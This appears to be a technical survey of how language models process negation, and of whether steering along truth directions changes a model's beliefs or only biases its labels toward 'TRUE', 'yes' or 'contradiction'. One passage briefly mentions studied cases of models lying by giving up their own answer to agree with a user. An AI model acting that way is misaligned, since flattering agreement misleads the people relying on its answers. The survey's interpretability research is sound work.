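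In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models usually respond to negation in the right direction, but about half the time too weakly to change which answer scores higher. They tested six open-weight models on 648 pairs of prompts, with and without "not", such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt had two candidate answers. The models scored the right candidate higher on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but on only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet adding "not" moved the scores toward the right candidate in 95% to 98% of pairs.

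According to Zhou and colleagues, attention heads in the middle-to-late layers outweigh the correct computation by promoting words associated with the negated one, such as "frog" for "amphibian". To test this, they restricted attention from a chosen layer onward so that the last token could attend only to itself and the first token, which kept it from collecting these associations. At the best layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so these attention heads cannot explain all the errors.

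They also considered whether a model builds a representation of "not Y" or only suppresses Y. They projected the output of middle-layer attention onto the vocabulary to see which words it promoted or demoted. For "not gas" it promoted "solid", and for "not in Asia" it promoted "America". A second language model, used as an annotator, found a promoted word related to "not Y" in more than 80% of examples, and a demoted word related to Y in more than 30%. The criterion was loose, since one related word among the top ten in any of several layers was enough. But it was equally loose for both hypotheses, and the comparison favours the hypothesis that the model builds a representation of "not Y".

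In both accounts, the model registers the "not", passes that information through other words in the prompt before it reaches the end, and then both suppresses the original answer and promotes an alternative. When the model fails, it is usually because something stronger overrides a correct response. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, likewise traced a much smaller model's sensitivity to negation mainly to a few attention heads in its middle layers.

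According to Zhou and colleagues, the model builds its alternative answer from the negated concept, but a separate shortcut overrides it. Yoon and colleagues instead describe the alternative as largely a stock reply, and the correction as too weak to override a well-supported answer. Differences between the prompts may explain some of this disagreement. "Not an amphibian" names the thing to exclude, so the model can combine the two words directly. "What is not the capital of Spain?" does not mention Madrid, so the model would have to retrieve it before excluding it. The Darrieux case can be written either way, as "Darrieux's mother tongue was not", which leaves the excluded language unstated, or as "Darrieux's mother tongue was not English", which names it.

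### Yes/no questions

A yes/no question states the whole claim, so the model does not have to generate an alternative. But the answer then depends on the wording of the negation.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 14,320 short questions. In a typical item, the model reads that Savir "must be" at a party and has to say whether it is true that he will probably be there. In the negated version, it has to say whether it is false that he will probably be there. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible, so the scores are for immediate answers. The table shows percent accuracy across all models.

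| Plain wording | Accuracy | Negated wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | 71.0 | Is it false that…? | 58.4 |
| Is it probable that…? | 71.4 | Is it not probable that…? | 56.5 |
| Is it correct that…? | 69.9 | Is it incorrect that…? | 56.0 |
| Is it valid to conclude that…? | 67.6 | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 48.8 |
| Does it follow that…? | 67.7 | Does it not follow that…? | 29.2 |

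Accuracy differs by at most four points among the plain wordings, but by up to 29 points among the negated ones. To isolate the effect of the word "not", Hasan and colleagues compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" in otherwise identical questions. Accuracy was 52.3% with the prefixed words and 33.6% with "not". The strongest models had some of the largest gaps. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 78.1% to 20.8% for Opus 4.7.

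A score of 17.5% on yes/no questions is far worse than guessing, so Sonnet 4.6 must be consistently interpreting them differently from the answer key. In ordinary English, people ask "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" to get agreement that he will. Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 84.5% of the questions with "not" and to 23.5% of those with a prefix, which fits that interpretation. This looks more like a reasonable response to an ambiguous question than a failure of logic, but either would ruin a negation test.

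The answer key is also debatable when a conclusion does not follow from its premise. For example, the premise that Savir might be at the party does not imply that Savir probably will be, so the key counts "yes" as the right answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" But the premise leaves open whether Savir's attendance is probable, so a careful reader could refuse to call it false. This confusion between "false" and "doesn't follow" may partly explain why Opus 4.7 scored 76.2% on negated questions about valid inferences and only 24.8% on those about invalid ones.

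Many of the models also strongly favored one answer. Hasan and colleagues measure this with a competence floor, which is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose right answer is "no". A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of 0.5. Qwen3 0.6B got 54.8% of all questions right by saying "yes" to nearly everything, but its floor was 0.095. Only 9 of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, and the highest was 0.675, for Gemma 4 31B. Computing the floor from plain questions alone gave much the same ranking, so negation reveals this bias but doesn't cause it.

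Other experimenters ask the model to label a statement instead of answering a question. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) collected 1,950 statements that were either faithful to known facts or made up, and added one "not" to each so that the correct label flipped. On the question-answering portion, Llama 3 8B labelled 76.5% of the original statements correctly but only 55.3% of the negated ones. On dialogue, it fell from 78.3% to 45.0%. The models tested were small ones from 2023 to 2025, and they tended to label negated statements as made up, whether or not they were. In a steering test, such a model would reject "Darrieux's mother tongue was not English" and so appear to have accepted that it was English, when it was only responding to the word "not".

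### Inference tasks

Models can do much better when the prompt supplies both sentences and they only have to compare them. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, gave models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. With three assumptions in the prompt, only one of them relevant, Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%. Of the seven models of this size that the researchers tried, only three exceeded 85% on all the tests, and the other four stayed below 60% when the assumption and the claim described different events.

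One proposal is that a successful model checks whether the sentences describe the same event and whether their polarities agree. It answers "true" if the polarities agree, "false" if they disagree, and "cannot be determined" if the events differ. Qwen3-8B's answers follow this pattern closely. Adding or removing a "not" in the relevant assumption changed the gap between its scores for "true" and "false" by 14.3 on average, while the same edit to an irrelevant assumption changed it by 0.4.

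To test for the mechanism directly, they located a small part of the activation that represented whether the polarities agreed, and replaced it with the corresponding part from a different prompt. The answer switched between "true" and "false" as predicted. They had found this part using only sentences with "did not", but the replacement also worked in at least 98.3% of cases with other forms, including "never", "it is not the case that" and "failed to". This is encouraging for anyone who wants to vary the wording of a negation test. However, the finding covers only sentences that describe the same event, and the part did not transfer reliably from prompts with mismatched events.

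Negation is harder for models in natural text. Doan and colleagues took 155 sentence pairs from MNLI, a standard collection of inference problems, and tested all four combinations of affirming and negating the two sentences in each pair. Qwen3-8B got 80.2% of the individual items right, but got all four right for only 54.8% of the pairs. Phi-4 Mini scored 54.8% and 18.1%. The lower figures are the relevant ones because a negation test requires the model to get several related answers right at once.

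Offering "unknown" as an answer avoids the confusion between "false" and "doesn't follow", but it also lets a model pass a consistency test by answering "unknown" to everything. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as consistent if negating the hypothesis swaps its "true" and "false" answers and leaves "unknown" unchanged. On 204 logic problems written as formulas, with no reasoning before the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "unknown" to 75.5% of all problems and 72.6% of those with a definite answer. GPT-5.2 did so for 41.5% of the problems with a definite answer. Asking about both the hypothesis and its negation, with follow-up questions when the two answers were undecided or in conflict, raised accuracy by 6.8 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. A steering experiment that offers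 "unknown" should therefore treat "unknown" answers to both a hypothesis and its negation as no result rather than a pass.

### Why a firmer belief could fail more often

Suppose an intervention really convinces a model that Darrieux's mother tongue was English, and the experimenter then prompts it with "Darrieux's mother tongue was not". A model with that belief should avoid "English". But models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it, so the more firmly this model holds the belief, the more likely it may be to reply "English".

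Here is how this could happen, with invented numbers. Suppose the model's preference for "English" is its log-probability minus that of the most likely alternative, and a "not" always lowers this preference by 4. If the model believes p mildly, with a preference of 2 on the plain prompt, its preference on the negated prompt is −2, and it picks "English" over the alternative only 12% of the time. If steering strengthens the belief and raises the plain preference to 6, the negated preference becomes 2, and the model picks "English" 88% of the time, so it fails the test even though its belief is firmer.

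A vector that added 4 to the score of the word "English" in every context would produce the same figures. Under these assumptions, an open negated question cannot distinguish a revised belief from an answer bias, however it is scored.

The real correction is not constant, and the evidence from Yoon and colleagues is a correlation across questions. They did not test whether raising a model's confidence in one answer changes its response to negation, which would settle the matter. Still, the worked example assumes the same explanation they gave for the failed cases, that the correction was too weak to overcome the support for the original answer.

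The open format has another weakness in the Darrieux case. An unedited model that has learned she spoke French may already correctly complete "Darrieux's mother tongue was not" with "English". If it gives the same word after the intervention, the experimenter cannot tell whether the intervention caused that answer or English was still the model's most likely alternative to French.

### Finding questions that the model can answer

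The first step is to test the model without steering, but asking it only the negated question about Darrieux isn't enough, because steering should change the right answer. The unsteered model should answer "yes" to "Was Darrieux's mother tongue something other than English?", and a successfully steered model should answer "no". A model that answers "yes" to any question containing a negation would pass the check before steering but couldn't pass the one after it.

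The experimenter therefore also needs matched facts of the same kind that the unsteered model already believes. Bette Davis, an American film actress, grew up speaking English, so the model should say "no" when the same question is about her. The unsteered model should also be about as sure of Davis's English as the steered model is of Darrieux's. If the unsteered model fails the negated question about such actresses 60% of the time, a similar failure rate for Darrieux is no evidence that steering failed to change the model's belief.

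This leads to competence filtering, which keeps only the questions that the unsteered model demonstrably understands. A wording qualifies if the model answers "no" for Davis and "yes" for Darrieux, and also gets the plain versions right. Both answers are required for the same reason as in the competence floor. A model that guesses would still pass one negated pair a quarter of the time, but it would have only a 1 in 64 chance of passing three differently worded pairs if its guesses were independent.

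Filtering would leave some models with few questions, as the 18.1% of complete sets for Phi-4 Mini suggests, and the conclusions would apply only to the facts and wordings that survived. It can also select the wrong facts, because the items on which the model avoids repeating itself may be the ones it is unsure about, and those could start to fail once steering has made it confident. Matching on confidence guards against this.

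Using several forms of negation is better than using one, but forms with a known second reading, such as "Is it not correct that p?" and "Does it not follow that p?", are poor choices. "Never" is risky for anything that can change over time, though this is mostly not a problem for a person's mother tongue. "Is it false that p?" is the best single choice on the figures from Hasan and colleagues, and it leaves the wording of p unchanged. But accuracy with it was 12.6 points lower than with "Is it true that p?", so it needs the same filtering as the other forms. Testing claims that p rules out, such as that Darrieux learned English from scratch as an adult, avoids these problems.

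It also helps to record log-odds, not just answers. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy on negated prompts was near 50%, but the scores moved the right way in more than 95% of pairs. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the models ignored negation. Steering could likewise lower a model's log-odds of "yes" to not-p without making it say "no", and the common and opposed shifts would show that change.

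Steering may damage the model's handling of negation. Subtracting the negation signal made Gemma 3 12B answer many negated questions as if they were not negated, and a vector meant for another purpose could happen to point partly in the same direction. To check, the experimenter can repeat the negated questions about Davis with steering on. If the model now gets those wrong too, its answers about Darrieux cannot show what it believes about her.

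A more drastic option is to train the model to handle negation before testing it. Yoon and colleagues devised a training method that requires a larger correction when the model's original answer is more confident. It raised Gemma 3 12B's answer change rate from 58.1% to 96.6% on the benchmark used for training and from 46.9% to 85.0% on the other five, with little effect on general ability. Ordinary finetuning on example answers did about as well on that measure, but largely by teaching the model a few stock replies. A score for the variety of its answers on the training benchmark fell from 90.9% to 8.0%. Both methods produce a different model, so an experimenter who wanted to know how steering affects the original would still have to test the original.

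## Does steering along a truth direction move a statement and its negation in opposite ways?

None of the main studies steered a statement and then asked the model about its negation, so the evidence on whether the two move in opposite ways is indirect. Some of it comes from experiments with truth directions, which have mostly measured whether steering a statement changes the model's label for that same statement. They show that a vector can change the label from "false" to "true". The rest comes from work on how models represent the truth of sentences with and without "not".

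### Relabelling a false statement as true

Most later work builds on an experiment by Marks and Tegmark with LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. They computed some truth directions from plain statements about cities, one true and one false for each city, and others from both these statements and their negations.

To decide where to steer, Marks and Tegmark patched single activations from a run on a statement about Toronto into a run on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and measured how far the model's label moved toward "TRUE". Patching activations over the statement's last word and full stop had a large effect, up to about layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B. They hypothesised that the model stores information there about whether the whole statement is true. In the 70B model, they saw this pattern for the city statements but not for the statements about Spanish words that they used in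 the steering test.

The researchers took the vector θ from activations at the full stop of statements presented alone. They scaled it so that adding θ to the average activation for false statements gives the same probe output as the average activation for true statements. The test prompt contained two labelled examples and then a new statement for the model to label TRUE or FALSE, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (it means "chair"). They added θ to every activation in the group they had located if the new statement was false, and subtracted it if the statement was true.

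They scored the result with the normalised indirect effect, or NIE. Let PD be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a set of statements. For false statements,

NIE = (PD of steered false statements − PD of false statements) / (PD of true statements − PD of false statements).

An NIE of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that the model labels steered false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PD is −0.80 for false statements and 0.80 for true ones, and that steering raises the PD of the false ones to 0.56. The NIE is then 1.36/1.60, or 0.85. The same formula applies to true statements with the roles swapped.

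| Text used to find θ | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
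| Ordinary text with a likely or unlikely last token | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary text with a likely or unlikely last token | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Including the negated statements improved both methods in all four conditions. The negated statements likely removed something from θ that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Better handling of "not" can't explain the improvement, since no test statement contained the word. Adding opposites doesn't always help, though. When Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to a set of "larger than" statements, the probes became more accurate on the Spanish statements, but the false-to-true effect of the difference of means in the 13B model fell from 0.71 to 0.26.

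The last row of the table is a reason to be cautious about what a changed label proves. Its vector comes from non-factual text that ended in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The vector contains no contrast between true and false, yet it had an NIE of 0.70 for false statements in the smaller model, possibly because truth and text probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements.

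In every condition, the score is the model's TRUE or FALSE label for the steered statement. Adding θ made the model label false statements TRUE, and subtracting it made the model label true statements FALSE, but a direction that only pushed the model toward the word "TRUE" would have both effects too. The text used to derive θ contained no labels, which is some evidence against a simple label bias. But this experiment doesn't test whether a model that now calls "'silla' means 'neighbor'" true would call "'silla' does not mean 'neighbor'" false.

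### Why a direction can reverse on negated sentences

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explain why probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. They found that two directions account for most of the difference between true and false statements. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements but from true to false in negated ones.

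Their model of an activation a is

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for that dataset, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is the statement's polarity (not the target proposition), +1 if affirmative and −1 if negated. They estimated both directions by least squares from statements on six topics, including animal classes, chemical symbols and inventors' home countries.

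A two-dimensional example shows how this leads to a reversal. We subtract μ from each activation, measure the result along the two directions, and assume that the polarity-sensitive part is twice as long as the general part.

| Statement | Truth | General coordinate | Polarity-sensitive coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Spain | False | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Spain | True | 1 | −2 |
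| Paris is not in France | False | −1 | 2 |

The polarity-sensitive coordinate is 2 whenever the sentence mentions France and −2 whenever it mentions Spain, so it tracks whether the two names belong together, regardless of the "not". Marks and Tegmark had suggested such a feature, which they called "close association", to explain their own data.

Using only the affirmative sentences gives the difference (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). Its dot product with the activation is 10 for "Paris is in France" and −10 for "Paris is in Spain", which is the right order. But it is −6 for "Paris is not in Spain" and 6 for "Paris is not in France", so the false negated sentence scores higher than the true one. With all four sentences, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0) and the polarity-sensitive part cancels out. The same cancellation probably explains why the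 negated city statements improved θ.

We can't predict from this example how steering affects a negated sentence. Adding (2, 4) to "Paris is not in France" moves it from (−1, 2) to (1, 6). Its general coordinate now matches that of a true sentence, but its polarity-sensitive coordinate has tripled and still has the sign of a false negated sentence. The model's label depends on how its later layers use the two coordinates. The NIE figures are weak evidence that the general part matters more. All the test sentences were affirmative, so the polarity-sensitive part of a vector from plain city statements pointed the right way, but the vector without that part worked better.

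Bürger and colleagues measured how well each direction separates true from false with the AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. In Llama 3 8B, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements on topics left out of the fitting. The AUROC of t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 families. These results come from reading activations, and the researchers listed steering within the two dimensions as future work.

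### The balance changes from layer to layer

The relative size of the two parts depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and t_G about 0.1, close to the four-to-one ratio in the Paris example. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33. In the middle layers, t_G explained more than t_P, whose share shrank. Probes fitted to plain city statements matched this pattern: between layers 4 and 10 they were nearly perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions, and in the middle layers they began to work on both.

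Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B. The axis separating true from false plain city statements and the axis for their negations pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then were at right angles, and finally lined up. The formula produces all three stages. If the polarity-sensitive part has length q and the other part has length g, the cosine of the angle between the two axes is (g² − q²)/(g² + q²). This is −0.6 in the Paris example, 0 when the parts are equally long, and close to 1 when the polarity-sensitive part has almost disappeared. A vector computed from plain statements can therefore represent something close to word association at one layer and something close to truth a few layers later.

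Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the differences to the model's ability instead in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the same statements with "not" added. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. The kind of probe made little difference in the stronger models, which suggests that the inconsistency comes from the model rather than the probing method.

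However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a topic could pass with a probe barely better than chance. They also used only one layer for each model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where the general and polarity-sensitive parts are about equal. A probe fitted to affirmative statements there should be near chance on negated ones, so small differences between topics could decide which ones pass. A later layer might have given a better result.

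Bao and colleagues also tested statements joined by "and" or "or", such as a claim that two cities are each in a named country. Probes trained on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B transferred to both kinds, though less well to "or" on three of the topics. This is encouraging for a general truth direction, since the model has to combine the truth of two claims. But they did not test whether the model uses what the probes detect when it answers, which they list as a limitation.

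A probe can also seem to handle negation when it is only reacting to an extra word. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) controlled for this by replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" in harmful and harmless claims. Consistency scores fell only in the models that had represented the opposition well. A steering experiment could use the same control. If "ttt" changes the steered model's answer as much as "not" does, the answer doesn't depend on negation.

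### Later steering experiments

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several truth directions in one model by training up to five vectors at right angles to one another. They trained each vector so that adding it would make the model answer "Yes" to a false statement, and removing it would make the model answer "No" to a true one but leave replies to unrelated instructions nearly unchanged. They removed a vector by ablation, which means subtracting the activation's component along it at every layer and every token.

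They then drew 64 random mixtures of the vectors, using only positive weights, and tested how often an intervention switched a correct answer. The "cone" in the title is the set of all such mixtures.

| Model | 1 vector | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
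| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

Only one vector in each set was noticeably similar to the ordinary difference of means, with a cosine of only about 0.1 to 0.2 in Gemma 2 9B. So quite different vectors can switch the answers of the larger models. They may not all represent truth, because a push toward "Yes" would meet the training goals equally well. The statements were all affirmative, "Yes" always meant "true", and the researchers blocked every other reply. Their check for side effects used instructions such as summarising and rewriting, where a tendency to agree with factual claims would hardly show.

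When Yu and colleagues lifted the restriction on replies, steered models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein", so steering probably doesn't just promote a single English word. A general tendency to agree or disagree could still explain these answers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also leaves that explanation open. Steering with a difference of means switched the True or False label in almost all cases except in Qwen, but this test, too, measured only the answer to the steered prompt and included no separate question about its negation.

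Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked whether the directions that classify truth most generally also steer best. They collected true and false claims of five kinds (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), along with several sorts of lying, including cases where a model gives up its own answer to agree with a user. To find general directions, they fitted a probe to all kinds at once, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this. They then fitted probes to each kind separately, using what remained of the activations. The strongest general direction classified every kind well, with accuracies of 0.85 to 1.00, while most of the specific directions worked only on the kind they were fitted to.

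The steering test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. Steering along the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are tiny, multiplying the ratio of the two probabilities by 1.05 and 0.93, and steering rarely changed which answer was more probable.

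The changes in each answer's probability are more informative than the averages. The general direction made both answers more likely, but it raised the wrong one more. The effective specific directions mainly lowered the wrong answer's probability and left the correct one's roughly unchanged. The general direction's effect therefore looks much more like a common shift than an opposed one, although two rival answers aren't a statement and its negation.

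The comparison was somewhat unfair to the general direction because the questions were all factual, while that direction also had to cover agreeing with users. The direction specific to agreeing with users did even worse. The training claims may also have confounded truth with polarity. For four of the five kinds, a language model wrote false claims by altering true ones, sometimes by inserting "not", and there was no matching set of true negated claims. A sentence with "not" in these sets is therefore more likely to be false, and a probe could use the word as a cue.

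The method used to fit a direction also matters. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three models, from the difference of means to the same vector adjusted for how much activations vary among true statements and among false ones, which usually makes a better probe. They scaled every vector to disturb the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's results in LLaMA-2-13B, where the difference of means had an NIE of 0.77 and logistic regression only 0.13. It could also explain why Ying and colleagues, who fitted probes by logistic regression, found such small effects.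 It doesn't explain, though, why their general direction did worse than their specific ones, since they fitted both the same way.

Reversing the sign of a vector is another useful check, because a vector that represents truth should have opposite effects when added and subtracted. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) ran this check on a direction for answer correctness. Adding and subtracting the direction had similar effects, which depended on the size of the push, and the few answers that changed came mostly from the same handful of borderline questions, so this looks like general disruption. The check tested a model's own answers, not its verdicts on stated claims, so the result doesn't contradict the relabelling experiments.

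### Steering a statement and then asking about its negation

The relabelling experiment would be easy to repeat on negated statements, but the result would be easy to misread. A general truth direction makes any sentence it is added to look more true, so it would shift p and not-p the same way. A polarity-sensitive vector, which mostly represents word association, could make p look true and not-p look false, as one would expect if the model had revised its belief.

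The table shows the expected effects if later layers use each vector as its geometry suggests. The last column shows the expected effect on a separate, unsteered sentence that expresses not-p when the vector is applied to p.

| Vector | On p: "TRUE" for p | On not-p: "TRUE" for not-p | On p: "TRUE" for not-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| General truth direction | Rises | Rises | Falls, if the verdict on p affects the answer |
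| Polarity-sensitive direction | Rises | Falls | Falls, if the verdict on p affects the answer |
| Push toward the word "TRUE" | Rises | Rises | Rises or stays the same |

None of these studies reports the measurement in the last column. Schouten and colleagues came closest with their work on steered premises, but they tested inference rather than negation. The relabelling experiments fill in the first column, where all three vectors give the same result.

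Marks and Tegmark's materials would be enough to run this test. The prompt would contain "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", with θ added only at the last word and the full stop. The next sentence, left unsteered, would say that "silla" does not mean "neighbor", and the model would label that sentence. The model should be one that labels such negated statements correctly without steering. It would also be safer to compute θ from prompts in the same format, because Poulis and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, asking whether a simple factual statement is correct makes the fitted truth direction almost perpendicular to the one from the bare statement.

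Even steering along a genuine truth direction might leave the model's answer about not-p unchanged. By the time the vector acts on the full stop, the model has already processed the word "silla", and it can retrieve the meaning "chair" from its weights again when it processes the negated sentence. Steering would then change the label for one sentence without changing what the model has stored about the word. Adding a second, unsteered copy of the original sentence would help test this. If the model labels the steered copy TRUE and the unsteered copy FALSE, steering has not made it treat the claim itself as true, and there is no reason to expect it to label the negation FALSE.

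## When does steering only favour a label or a "yes"?

A steering vector can favour one answer when the examples used to build it pair that answer with the property the experimenter wants. The relabelling experiments with truth directions couldn't rule this out, because a push toward the word "TRUE" would also have changed the model's labels. Studies that controlled for such pushes have found vectors that favoured one label, disagreement in general, or whichever answer was already more likely. However, vectors for unrelated concepts have produced little general push toward "yes".

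### A repair that broke other answers

Yuan and Vlachos asked models whether a hypothesis follows from a premise or contradicts it. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered "entailment" almost every time. On 16,384 items, it got at least 99.7% of each kind of entailment right and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

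Some of the contradictions are debatable. According to the answer key, if Alice is next to Bob and Bob is next to Charlie, Alice can't be next to Charlie, but three people at a round table could all sit next to each other. The marriage items don't have this problem, and the model failed all of those too.

To build a steering vector, the researchers needed runs in which the model detected a contradiction. They took 100 such successes from prompts that included worked examples, and 100 ordinary failures. All 200 inputs were contradictions, which kept the subject matter similar. But the successes ended with the word "contradiction" and the failures with "entailment", so the vector picked up the label. Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound. It can arise whenever a model's failures are concentrated on questions with the same right answer.

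Adding the vector only to contradiction items raised accuracy on those items to 100%. Accuracy on entailment items could not change, because the vector was never added to them. When it was added to 500 entailment items, accuracy on them fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model labelled 298 of them "contradiction", up from 2.

They turned this check into an audit called Cross-Rule Transfer, which has four steps:

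1. Find kinds of question that use the same answer labels and that the unsteered model gets right at least 95% of the time.
2. Steer on all of these questions, without using the right answer to decide where to steer.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy, count how many errors use the label that the vector was meant to promote, and test whether the change could be chance.
4. Call the intervention a repair if accuracy stays at 95% or more, and a label bias if accuracy falls and most of the errors use the promoted label.

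The questions must share the same labels. Researchers often check for side effects on unrelated tasks, such as a trivia quiz, but a push toward "contradiction" can't show up there because "contradiction" isn't a plausible answer to a trivia question.

Accuracy fell by a similar amount across five samples of 500 items. A vector computed by principal component analysis instead reduced accuracy to 44.2%. On ordinary sentences from the MNLI collection, a vector built from the model's failures there reduced accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4%.

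### Comparing the vector with a bias on the label

Yuan and Vlachos ran four further controls to find out whether the vector did anything more than promote a word.

They first replaced the vector with a constant added directly to the label's score, set to match the vector's effect on that score. On three other reasoning benchmarks, the constant and the vector gave identical accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both made Llama answer "contradiction" to everything, as any strong enough push toward that label would. On one benchmark, Llama switched from always answering "entailment" to always answering "contradiction", and its accuracy stayed at 50%.

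They also shuffled the success and failure labels before computing the vector, and the resulting vector still turned every "entailment" into "contradiction". Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Shuffling should leave the two averages almost equal, but the small difference that remains probably lies mostly along the label axis, where these activations vary most. Scaling that difference to a fixed length would make it large again.

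The third control transferred the vector to Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct using a linear map fitted from Llama's activations to Qwen's. Qwen's accuracy on the target items rose from 6.2% to 96.6%, but stayed at 6.2% with a random map. Two models could share a direction for a label more easily than one for a reasoning step, although the experiment doesn't rule out a shared reasoning step. Finally, steering at layer 2 instead of layer 13 raised accuracy only from 63.4% to 78.9% and made 3,465 correct answers wrong. The vector therefore works best near the output, as a label bias would.

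The best evidence comes from a test that varied when the model was steered. The model was supposed to write out its reasoning before giving a label. Steering fixed all the contradictions when applied only at the label, and none when applied only during the reasoning.

The researchers did not measure the angle between the vector and the direction that separates the two label words, which would have been the most direct check. The paper's text and table also conflict. According to the text, no steering strength restores the contradictions without ruining the entailment items, but the table shows 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5. The table's unsteered figure, 69.6%, is the model's accuracy on the mixed set, so the other figures seem to include entailment items. If they do, weaker steering may have restored the contradictions without ruining the entailment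 items.

The audit also covers only one model, with about a billion parameters. Gemma-4-E4B-It qualified too, with 98.9% of entailment items right, but Yuan and Vlachos report no audit of it. Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct did not qualify because it got only 45.2% of the entailment items right before steering. Its vector pointed the other way, toward "entailment", and raised that figure to 74.2%. This fits a label bias, but the audit is meant to detect damage to an ability that Qwen mostly lacked before steering.

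The original failure is also less widespread than it looks. Twelve of the 18 models tested on the largest set detected fewer than 1% of the contradictions. But five of those twelve got less than 5% of all items right on a two-way choice, so they probably failed to give a usable label.

### A boost to the answer that is already ahead

Cross-Rule Transfer would miss the bias described in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. When a model already gets a question right, its leading answer is the correct one, so boosting that answer does no harm.

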